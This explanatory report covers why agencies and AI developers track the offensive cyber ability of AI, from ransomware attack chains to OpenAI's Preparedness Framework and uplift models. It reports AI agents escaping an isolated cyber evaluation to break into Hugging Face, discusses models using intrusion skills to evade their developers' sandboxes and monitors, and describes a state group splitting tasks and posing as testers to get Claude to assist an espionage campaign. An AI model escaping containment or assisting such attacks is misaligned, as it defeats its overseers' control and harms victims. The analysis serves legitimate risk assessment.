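# Why governments and AI companies track the offensive cyber capability of AI

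## Background: cyber attacks, AI agents and the bodies that watch them

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access, steal or disrupt. States and criminal gangs have long had it, and AI models now have some of it too. Three kinds of body try to monitor what the models can do and how people misuse them: national cyber agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), government institutes that test AI models, and the companies that build the models. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

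Knowing what people do in a cyber attack makes it easier to discuss what AI might change. Ransomware is a convenient example because it is common and some victims have published long accounts of their attacks. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand money for the key. Most gangs now also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

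### One ransomware attack, stage by stage

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In the early hours of 14 May 2021, criminals set off the Conti ransomware on its network. The HSE's board hired the accountancy firm PwC to find out how the attack had happened. PwC's report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), describes the whole attack chain, the sequence of stages in an intrusion from choosing a target to the final theft or damage.

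In most ransomware cases, criminals collect ways into computers in bulk, with no particular organisation in mind, and look afterwards at whose computers they can reach, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 white paper from Britain's NCSC and National Crime Agency. Specialists called initial access brokers do much of this sifting. They buy stolen passwords in batches or scan the internet for weak machines, check that each way in still works, discard the home computers, estimate the size of the network behind each remaining one and look up its owner's finances in company registers. A stolen login typically costs under $100, but a broker can sell one for thousands, mostly because of this sifting, once it is known to work and to belong to a wealthy victim.

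The attacker then has to get in. At the HSE this took one email, which arrived on 16 March 2021 with a Microsoft Excel file attached. The recipient opened the file two days later and infected the workstation. It takes skill to write a message that a busy person will believe, and to alter the malicious software so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. Some criminal services do only the second of these.

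Attackers also commonly get in through a flaw in the software itself. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* defines the relevant terms in its glossary. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system or process, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. A flaw is called a zero-day if no fix exists yet. Once the vendor issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known or n-day vulnerability, but attackers can still exploit it on any system whose owner has not installed the fix.

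Finding a zero-day can take experts a long time, and most ransomware gangs do not try. The NCSC and National Crime Agency point out that there are enough neglected machines for criminals to buy an exploit for an n-day or adapt a published one. The fix also helps criminals, because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after it. In most cases, an exploit is circulating on criminal forums within a week. One exception is the gang Cl0p, which used zero-days in several file-transfer products to attack a great many victims.

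The ways attackers break in change over time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Of these, 32% began with exploits, 11% with phone calls that tricked staff, and only 6% with phishing emails like the one used against the HSE.

Attackers can do little with one infected workstation, because an ordinary employee's account cannot switch off security software or reach the central servers. They need to gain privileges, which in practice means taking over administrators' accounts. PwC found that the HSE's attackers had taken over a significant number of them. This stage requires someone who can explore an unfamiliar network, work out which accounts matter and keep trying when an approach fails. Attackers often use the same tools as system administrators and authorised security testers, so it is hard to recognise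 the tools' presence as a sign of crime.

Prices in the criminal market suggest that the skill to break into networks is scarcer than the skill to write ransomware. Writing ransomware is not especially difficult, and the source code of one well-known strain was on offer for as little as $2,000. Under the most common business model, ransomware as a service, a core group supplies the software and "affiliates" obtain the access and carry out the intrusion. Affiliates do more of the work and need more skill, so they get the larger share of the ransom. The core group kept about 45% until recently, according to the NCSC and National Crime Agency, and has kept less since competition grew. Sometimes one gang breaks in and another takes over. According to Kutscher, the median time for that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the gang that breaks in now tends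 to install its partner's tools during the initial infection.

Administrator accounts let the attackers spread. They first compromised the HSE's own servers on 7 May, about seven weeks after the email, and compromised seven hospitals between 8 and 12 May. This was easier than it should have been because the network was "flat", meaning that staff could reach any application from anywhere and an intruder had much the same freedom. More than 30,000 workstations also ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting.

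Intruders at this stage put much of their effort into avoiding notice, but some of the activity in the HSE attack was noticed. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May, another passed alerts to the HSE on 12 May, and on 13 May the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threats that its software had not dealt with. None of this led the HSE to open an investigation. One hospital and the Department of Health did act, and stopped the attackers from doing the same to their networks.

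The attackers still had to steal data and encrypt systems. They spent 12 and 13 May browsing folders and opening files, and at one in the morning on 14 May they ran the ransomware. HSE managers later estimated that it had encrypted 80% of the organisation's systems. The HSE switched off everything else to contain the damage. That morning 31 of the 54 hospitals announced cancellations, radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and staff went back to pen and paper.

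Under EU rules the HSE counts as an operator of critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, transport and finance. Damage to these systems affects people who never had any dealings with the attacker. The HSE refused to pay. The criminals posted the decryption key anyway on 20 May, but the last servers were not restored until September. PwC judged that the attackers' techniques were relatively well known and that a more sophisticated attack could have done far more clinical harm.

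The same chain may run much faster. The British Library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) dates the first trace of an intruder on its network to 23:29 on 25 October 2023, and the first movement across it to three minutes later. Monitoring software blocked the suspicious activity within the hour. Staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account. In the early hours of 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the network, and by morning nobody could log in.

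The Library cannot be certain how the gang got in. Most likely, the gang used the password of an account with administrator rights to log in to a server that did not require a second proof of identity. If so, it had those rights as soon as it logged in. The gang copied whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel drives, then searched the rest for file names containing words such as "passport" or "confidential". It also destroyed servers, which did the Library more harm than the theft, because the Library had safe copies of its digital collections but nowhere to restore them to.

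The time between entry and discovery was eight weeks in one case and probably at least three days in the other, where the exact moment of entry may never be known. The median across Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days.

### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot answers a question and stops. Someone using it for an intrusion would have to describe the situation, copy and run the suggested command, paste the result back and ask what to do next. The person is involved in every step and needs to know enough to ask sensible questions.

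An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, similarly distinguishes agents, which complete multi-step tasks on the user's behalf, from simpler systems that only answer queries. The difference is partly due to the software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold. The scaffold runs each command the model produces and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next command. A scaffold can also split a large task into smaller ones. Newer "reasoning" models also contribute, because working through a problem in written steps before they answer helps them keep track of a long job.

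An intrusion takes many steps, and nobody can write them all out beforehand because each depends on what the last one revealed. On 18 March the HSE's attackers had one workstation and could not have known which accounts, servers or hospitals they would reach from it. An AI system that gives good advice about any single step is therefore still some way from being able to carry out a whole intrusion.

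If a task takes twenty steps and a single failure ends it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A modest gain in reliability, hardly noticeable in a conversation, can therefore turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. This calculation underestimates real agents, which can back up and try something else, although on a live network each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. The effect of reliability on long tasks is one reason AISI records the length of the tasks a model can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need.

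### Who watches, and what they can see

National cyber agencies defend a country's networks and assess the threats to them. The United States has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Britain has the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). Being part of GCHQ gives the NCSC access to classified intelligence, which it uses in its assessments along with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

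The NCSC also hears from victims. When the British Library found it was locked out one Saturday morning, NCSC staff were in its crisis meeting by two that afternoon. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

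Agencies work backwards from an attack, and a good deal of the evidence is missing. Some victims pay the ransom without disclosing the attack. A typical ransomware case involves so many criminals that investigators often cannot attribute it to any one of them, and the British Library's attackers deleted the records that would have shown their route. It is harder still to establish whether an AI model helped write an email or a piece of code. Occasionally the evidence is clear. Kutscher describes a password-stealing program that checks the victim's machine for AI tools and uses them to search for configuration files.

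AI institutes study the models themselves. The main ones are AISI and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by its December 2025 report. It gives models questions and self-contained hacking puzzles, and it puts agents into cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a human or AI attacker tries to reach a goal. It also studies uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it.

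Some of this work takes place before a model is released, so that developers can fix weaknesses first, as the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains. An institute can therefore find out what a model is able to do before any criminal has tried it, though not whether anyone is trying. The UK government describes the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use". AISI and the NCSC partly make up for this limit by working together. AISI consults the NCSC when building its harder ranges, and the NCSC uses the results in its public warnings, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

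AI companies get the earliest evidence of what a model can do, because they can test it while they are still training it. After release, they have usage logs, which government bodies don't routinely have, showing what people typed, what the model produced and which account was used. A company can catch misuse in progress and close the account. But it sees only how its own customers use the model, so it may not know whether an attack they planned with it ever reached a victim. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer has no logs of what people do with it on their own machines.

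### When it started

Most of this tracking began within a few months around the end of 2023. The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in early November, and AISI began testing frontier models the same month. In December, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would track dangerous abilities in its models. The NCSC issued its first assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat in January 2024. A second, in May 2025, made projections to 2027, and the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has since extended them to 2028.

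## Why offensive cyber is on the list of tracked capabilities

AI companies and AI institutes could test for many dangers, so they have had to explain why they chose offensive cyber capability. National cyber agencies don't have to justify watching for attacks on networks, because that is their job.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) listed four categories of risk to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act and keep itself running without people. OpenAI called these a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

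The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a test for deciding which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Cybersecurity qualified, as did biological and chemical capability and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), but persuasion did not. OpenAI has since promised another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

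### Cyber against the five criteria

Under OpenAI's severity criterion, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company deliberately set this threshold high and deals with lesser harms, such as an ordinary ransomware attack, by other means. To cause $200 billion of damage, attackers would have to do $200 million of damage to each of a thousand organisations, or hit something that many organisations depend on.

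The criterion requires a plausible account of how cyber capability could do that much harm, and OpenAI's account is thin. OpenAI warns that automation could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At a higher level of capability, it says, a lone actor who could break into any software might cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. OpenAI doesn't estimate the harm in either scenario, though it writes in the same table that a new biological agent could kill millions. Cyber therefore meets the criterion on the basis of scenarios alone, and a reader who finds them far-fetched has reason to doubt that it belongs on the list.

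To count as plausible, a risk needs a causal pathway from the AI model to the harm. OpenAI described one in 2023, arguing that carrying out an attack is a scarce skill that people mostly learn from experience, so a model that could replace professionals or speed them up would make attacks better or more numerous. The ransomware market supports the premise that this skill is scarce, since the affiliates who break in take the larger share of the ransom. OpenAI also distinguished between kinds of exploit. Weak ones are already cheap and easy to buy, so a model that produced more of them would not relieve a shortage. Exploits that take over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything are scarce, and once somebody has made one, attackers of many skill levels could use it.

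The second pathway is that a model could use its cyber skills against its own developer's controls. Developers confine their models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitor what the models do there. A model that was good at intrusion and could work alone for long periods might get past both, and OpenAI would then lose the ability to track the other risks on the list. This is a reason to track offensive cyber capability even if criminals gain little from AI. The risk became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

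The "net new" condition is harder for cyber to meet. It requires an outcome that nobody could cause with existing tools and without frontier AI, and the company gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. States and gangs were breaking into hospitals, banks and ministries well before any model could help them. Cyber can still qualify because the definition also counts an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. For example, it would be new for someone with no training to shut down a hundred hospitals in a week, whereas an experienced gang could already shut down one. So an attack in which the criminal used AI proves little until someone has established how much the AI added to what the criminal could already do.

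Measurability is the criterion that offensive cyber meets best. Researchers have long used capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they can give the same exercises to a model. The scores are also rising fast enough to be worth tracking. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. However, the criterion also requires tests to "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and solving a practice puzzle is far from causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

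The last criterion, which offensive cyber fits least well, is that the severe harm must either be felt immediately or be inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

### Can victims recover?

After a cyber attack, staff can rebuild servers, change passwords and install the missing fix, whereas nobody can recall a biological virus that has escaped into the population. Ireland's health service refused to pay its attackers and still restored its last servers within about four months. The harm also grows with the length of the outage. Even a very bad attack does not cost hundreds of billions of dollars in the first few hours, so people have time to respond before the harm becomes severe in OpenAI's sense. On this view, most cyber harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable, and the capability should be a lower priority. Where OpenAI sets out its criteria, it does not argue that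 cyber meets the one requiring instantaneous or irremediable harm.

The harm in Ireland was immediate, with hospitals cancelling appointments within hours, but it was far smaller than the framework's definition of severe. So even if the criterion only requires the harm to be felt at once, the Irish case does not show that severe harm would meet it.

Restoring computers doesn't undo the harm people suffer while the services that rely on them are down. The Irish servers came back, but that didn't help a patient who had needed radiotherapy in May. If an attack cuts off power or water for long enough, people may die before engineers restore the supply. Recovery also depends on other equipment and services. The British Library's backups were of little use without servers, and an organisation without electricity or a working telephone network would be worse off. Politicians tend to give the same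 examples when they explain their concern. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of a US bill on AI and cyber defence, spoke of "our power grids, hospitals, and financial systems", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The other good reply is that many attacks could come at once. A victim today recovers partly because most other organisations are not under attack that week. The NCSC handled 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, or roughly one every four or five days. If all 80 had happened in a single week, the victims would have been competing for the same few specialists and replacement equipment, and they might not all have recovered. Cl0p's mass attacks through file-transfer products were a partial example of this, carried out without AI.

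Neither reply covers every kind of cyber attack. The argument from dependence applies only to targets whose failure can kill people or halt an economy, and many of those have manual fallbacks, as the Irish hospitals had pen and paper. If a mass attack relies on one flaw or one tool, defenders who work out how to stop it can tell everyone else. So cyber, unlike a contagious pathogen, meets the last criterion only if the attack hits critical infrastructure hard or hits so many organisations that help runs out.

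### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk and gave it four danger levels, as it did for cyber. These ranged from writing something about as convincing as a poor-quality article to talking almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI called the highest level a powerful weapon for "controlling nation-states, extracting secrets, and interfering with democracy". It was concerned that strong persuasion, which normally takes a lot of human effort, would become available from a model at almost no cost.

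That sounds plausible and would count as net new on grounds of cost, but the revision removed persuasion anyway. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", pointing in particular to its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need societal solutions. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

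Severe harm is defined in deaths or dollars, which suits offensive cyber better than persuasion. A bank's failure to make payments has a cost in dollars, but nobody knows how to express a swung election in either unit. Persuasion is also harder to measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about its legal duties, says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but that its approach to harmful manipulation is still "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing before release. Persuasion can still do harm, but a company using this definition of severe harm has little means of assessing it.

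OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability from the tracked list to a list of subjects for further research, although hardly anyone doubts that a nuclear explosion would be severe. The company's reasons were that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. A place on the tracked list therefore means that a danger is bad enough and that a private company can study it, not that it is among the worst.

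Dropping persuasion also changed where social engineering is covered. Social engineering means tricking people, such as help desk staff, into giving access. The 2023 version counted tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion. The 2025 version lists social engineering under long-range autonomy, which is one of the research subjects, and doesn't mention it in the cyber danger levels. Yet a model's skill at social engineering is still part of its offensive cyber capability, and 17% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 investigations began this way.

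### How cyber differs from biology

Biology passes the severity test more easily than cyber does. But cyber is more practical to monitor, which partly explains why so much of the published evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns hacking.

The first advantage is in testing. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests what a model knows about five stages: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering ingredients online. OpenAI has to end these tests well before anyone makes a weapon. To find out whether good answers lead to success in the lab, researchers need wet-lab studies, in which people carry out real laboratory work. OpenAI counts these studies among its most resource-intensive evaluations. Because it now releases models so often, it reserves them for occasional "deep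 dives" and routinely uses automated tests instead.

Offensive cyber capability suits automated testing. An agent can carry out a complete attack in a cyber range (a simulated network) without putting anyone's data at risk, and a program can check the result. Testers can run the same attack a hundred times and count the successes. This lets them measure the activity they worry about directly, on a small scale, whereas people testing for biological risks have to rely on proxy tasks.

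This is safe as long as models can't get out of the test environment, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that they may be able to. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI halted all frontier-model workloads in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one. It now requires stronger isolation for any code a model has written, and is building its networks so that a single breach should not give a model a route to the internet. In mid-August, a significant number of tests and training runs were still waiting for the new controls. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at the company's Critical level for cyber for the first time. Testing models safely takes more work as they get better at intrusion, so cyber may lose some of this advantage over biology.

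Cyber also has a record to learn from, because people attack networks every day and the attacks leave behind logs, malicious files, ransom notes and sometimes a long public report. If AI made attacks more common or faster, these records should show some sign of it, and an agency could compare them with its earlier predictions. The records are far from complete, but they are good enough to reveal when a prediction is badly wrong. There is very little comparable evidence for biological attacks. OpenAI notes that safeguards may be needed against "harms that have never been realized", which is reasonable, but events have not tested the estimates behind those safeguards.

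Cyber capabilities are also dual use. OpenAI applies the term to all its tracked categories, including biology, where a model that knows how pathogens work can help to find cures. But the helpful and harmful uses overlap much more in cyber. Defenders and attackers both have to find an unknown flaw in a program before they can write a patch or an exploit for it. Designing a new pathogen, by contrast, does not produce a vaccine, and OpenAI noted in 2023 that defences against new biological threats are much weaker or don't exist.

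One reason to track cyber capability is that it is dual use. Training the skill out of a model, the simplest precaution, would also take it away from defenders. A company that keeps the skill has to decide who may use it and with what supervision, which requires knowing how strong the skill is. OpenAI's plans follow this reasoning. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI* reports that they include special access for vetted defenders and an agent called Aardvark, which looks for flaws in code and suggests repairs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) again describes better defence and faster attacks as products of the same progress.

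People who want fewer restrictions on AI also appeal to dual use. They argue that the longer defenders go without a capable model, the longer flaws stay unfixed. Measuring the capability gives both sides of this debate a common estimate of how much defenders and attackers would each gain from such a model, though it cannot show which group will use it first.

### What the institutes say they are for

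On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced in Munich that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

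It is unclear how much the renaming changed. Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) explained his reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later. He thought the new name was closer to what the public expected of such a body, and he reported "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, though he gave no figures. He also told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from, and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Cyber was already part of the institute's work, so the main effect of the renaming was to show the public which of its subjects ministers cared about.

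The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the industry, was among those who disliked the announcement. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* pointed to the new institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and took the announcement as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. The statement added that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities and can therefore become a threat to national security. A narrow focus on offensive capability could miss this risk, which is different from the risk of attackers using AI.

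The American institute changed its name less than four months later, with a sharper political message. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The renamed centre kept cybersecurity among its priorities. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Much like OpenAI's "measurable", "demonstrable" is a criterion that hacking meets easily, because a tester can show a sceptical official a model breaking into a computer.

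Unlike AISI's, CAISI's remit also includes competition between countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to assess both American and adversary systems, and to look for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. CAISI was also to be the industry's main contact in government, working through voluntary agreements.

The government has since renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the new name follows an executive order that requires officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press article published in Spanish by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad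 de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

The US government has again singled out cyber. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The order behind it asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration asked for this early access even though it had come in promising fewer rules for AI.

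### Cyber offence in law

Tracking is no longer entirely voluntary for the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how they can meet similar duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both. The framework's categories are cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of tracked capabilities.

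The bar for harm is also much lower. The risks to assess include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The dollar threshold is at most a two-hundredth of the one in the company's own definition of severe harm, so cyber qualifies much more easily, and one bad attack on a large organisation might be enough. But the threshold applies to each incident separately. A wave of ransomware attacks costing $50 million each would never reach it, though together they could in principle amount to severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

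An AI agent that attacked a network on its own initiative could count as both an offensive cyber risk and a loss of control. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and ransomware attacks normally involve extortion and theft.

The definition of cyber offence concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", and it describes two ways a model might enable them. The model might significantly lower the barriers to entry, so that people who could not mount such an attack before now can. It might also significantly increase the impact of offensive operations by automating the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits, by helping during the operation, or by letting attackers run many more operations at once.

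## More attackers, and more attacks from each

There have always been more organisations worth attacking than people able to attack them. AI could ease that shortage by giving more people the skill for sophisticated attacks, which *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls capability uplift. It could also let experienced attackers work faster or on a larger scale, which the paper calls throughput uplift. With capability uplift, investigators should see attackers they haven't encountered before, while throughput uplift should result in more victims of attackers they already know.

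### Four factors

Expected harm, meaning the average over many possible years, is the product of four things:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success does $1 million of damage. Together the gangs make 10,000 attempts, of which 200 succeed, causing $200 million of damage. If AI lets each gang make 250 attempts instead of 50 (throughput uplift), the expected harm rises to $1 billion. If AI instead brings in another 800 equally skilled gangs (capability uplift), the expected harm also rises to $1 billion. If both happen, it rises 25-fold, to $5 billion.

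The newcomers would probably be less skilled, though. Someone who couldn't attack anything last year is likely to give up sooner, fail more often and pick smaller victims. If the 800 new gangs make ten attempts each, succeed 1% of the time and do $250,000 of damage per success, they add only $20 million to the total harm, an increase of 10%, even though there are five times as many attackers.

Extra attempts by experienced gangs would also be worth less than their first 50, because gangs go after the most profitable targets first. But if 2% of those extra attempts still succeed and each success does $250,000 of damage, they add $200 million and double the total.

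Different assumptions could reverse this ranking. A gang that wants a ransom has some reason to keep its victim in business, unlike a person who only wants to destroy things. If one such newcomer did $500 million of damage to a power grid, that damage would outweigh everything else in the example. So people who worry mainly about capability uplift often worry more about the last factor, damage per success, than about the number of attackers.

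Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks throughput uplift will also change who gets attacked. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they studied only valuable targets closely, and everyone else faced nothing worse than automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can use them to examine a small firm's forgotten web addresses, old software and archived pages. Roth concludes that being obscure no longer protects anyone, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

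The formula is a simplification, because the factors affect each other. More attempts give defenders more warning, which should lower the chance that each one succeeds. Many successful attacks at once can overwhelm the people who help victims recover, which raises the damage from each attack.

### Which stages are expensive

An attacker can make more attempts when each one takes less work, and some stages of an attack take far more work than others. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their framework on this observation. They argue that the main risk from frontier AI is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to require a lot of it.

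The paper uses a version of the attack chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has seven stages: studying the target, preparing the malicious code, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing the code, controlling it remotely, and stealing or damaging something. The method resembles how economists measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. Here the basket is seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

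For each kind, they ask how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against other targets. They write tests for the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers tend to get stuck, and run a model on them. They propose combining the savings the model gives attackers into one score, which can give more weight to common or serious attacks.

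Another invented example shows why they focus on bottlenecks. Suppose a ransomware gang can work 2,000 hours a year and each attack takes 100 hours.

| Stage | Hours by hand | Cheap stages automated | Costliest stage cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Writing the email | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Getting into the first computer | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Taking over administrator accounts and spreading | 50 | 50 | 5 |
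| Stealing and encrypting data | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Negotiating the ransom | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 55 |
| Attacks per year | 20 | 21 | 36 |

This gang can carry out one more attack a year with a model that does all the research and writes perfect phishing emails, and 16 more with a model that does most of the work of taking over administrator accounts. Stealing and encrypting data is then the largest part of the gang's work, so further progress on administrator accounts would make little difference.

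Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines is an example of a stage that already took little effort. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* quotes an FBI affidavit about QScan, a tool used by a Chinese state-sponsored group. On a single day in 2024, QScan processed more than two million scanning and exploit tasks, or about 23 a second. A group with a tool like that has little to gain from an AI model that only scans.

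Hours measure throughput uplift well but capability uplift poorly, because a novice who cannot take over an administrator account will still fail after 500 hours. If two stages of an attack are beyond the novice and AI helps with only one, the chance of success is still zero. Throughput can therefore improve a little with each new model, while capability uplift may hardly show until AI covers the last missing stage, and then appear quite suddenly.

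Novices can already use criminal markets to buy parts of an attack they can't manage alone, such as access to a network or the ransomware itself. AI adds capability only where it is better, cheaper or easier to get than what is already for sale. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, written by an executive at the software company GitLab, cites a 2025 case in which criminals with minimal technical skill used Anthropic's Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. This is capability uplift, but at a stage that was already cheap, and the buyers still had to break into a target's systems.

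Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests on an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They commissioned 50 new challenges, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training, and allowed it 30 commands per attempt. The model solved both trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a high-impact one, and that AI was helping attackers work faster and at larger scale more than it was giving them new abilities.

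Newer models are far more capable, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The method remains more useful, though the study only partly follows it. The framework is meant to measure how much AI reduces an attacker's costs, but the main results are success rates on puzzles, and a 16% success rate can't be converted into hours saved.

### Early misuse

The basket drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. Most of the examples in the paper are modest. Attackers asked for help researching published vulnerabilities, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, adding encryption to malicious code and picking out the sensitive documents in a large set of stolen files. The total doesn't show how many of these attempts led to a successful intrusion.

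In 2025, the Russian state group APT28 emailed victims a program called LameHug, which sent written descriptions of tasks to an open-weight Chinese model and ran the commands that came back. The program contained no harmful commands of its own, which helped it get past software that looks for known malicious code. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the American research organisation MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. People had scripted every decision, and the model filled in only the low-level details. Russo expected later attacks to leave more of the decisions to models, so that one operator could handle many targets.

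### GTG-1002

Two months after the LameHug report, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that came much closer to Russo's description. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built a framework around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A person chose the target. The framework then divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also pretended to be security firm employees testing their clients' defences.

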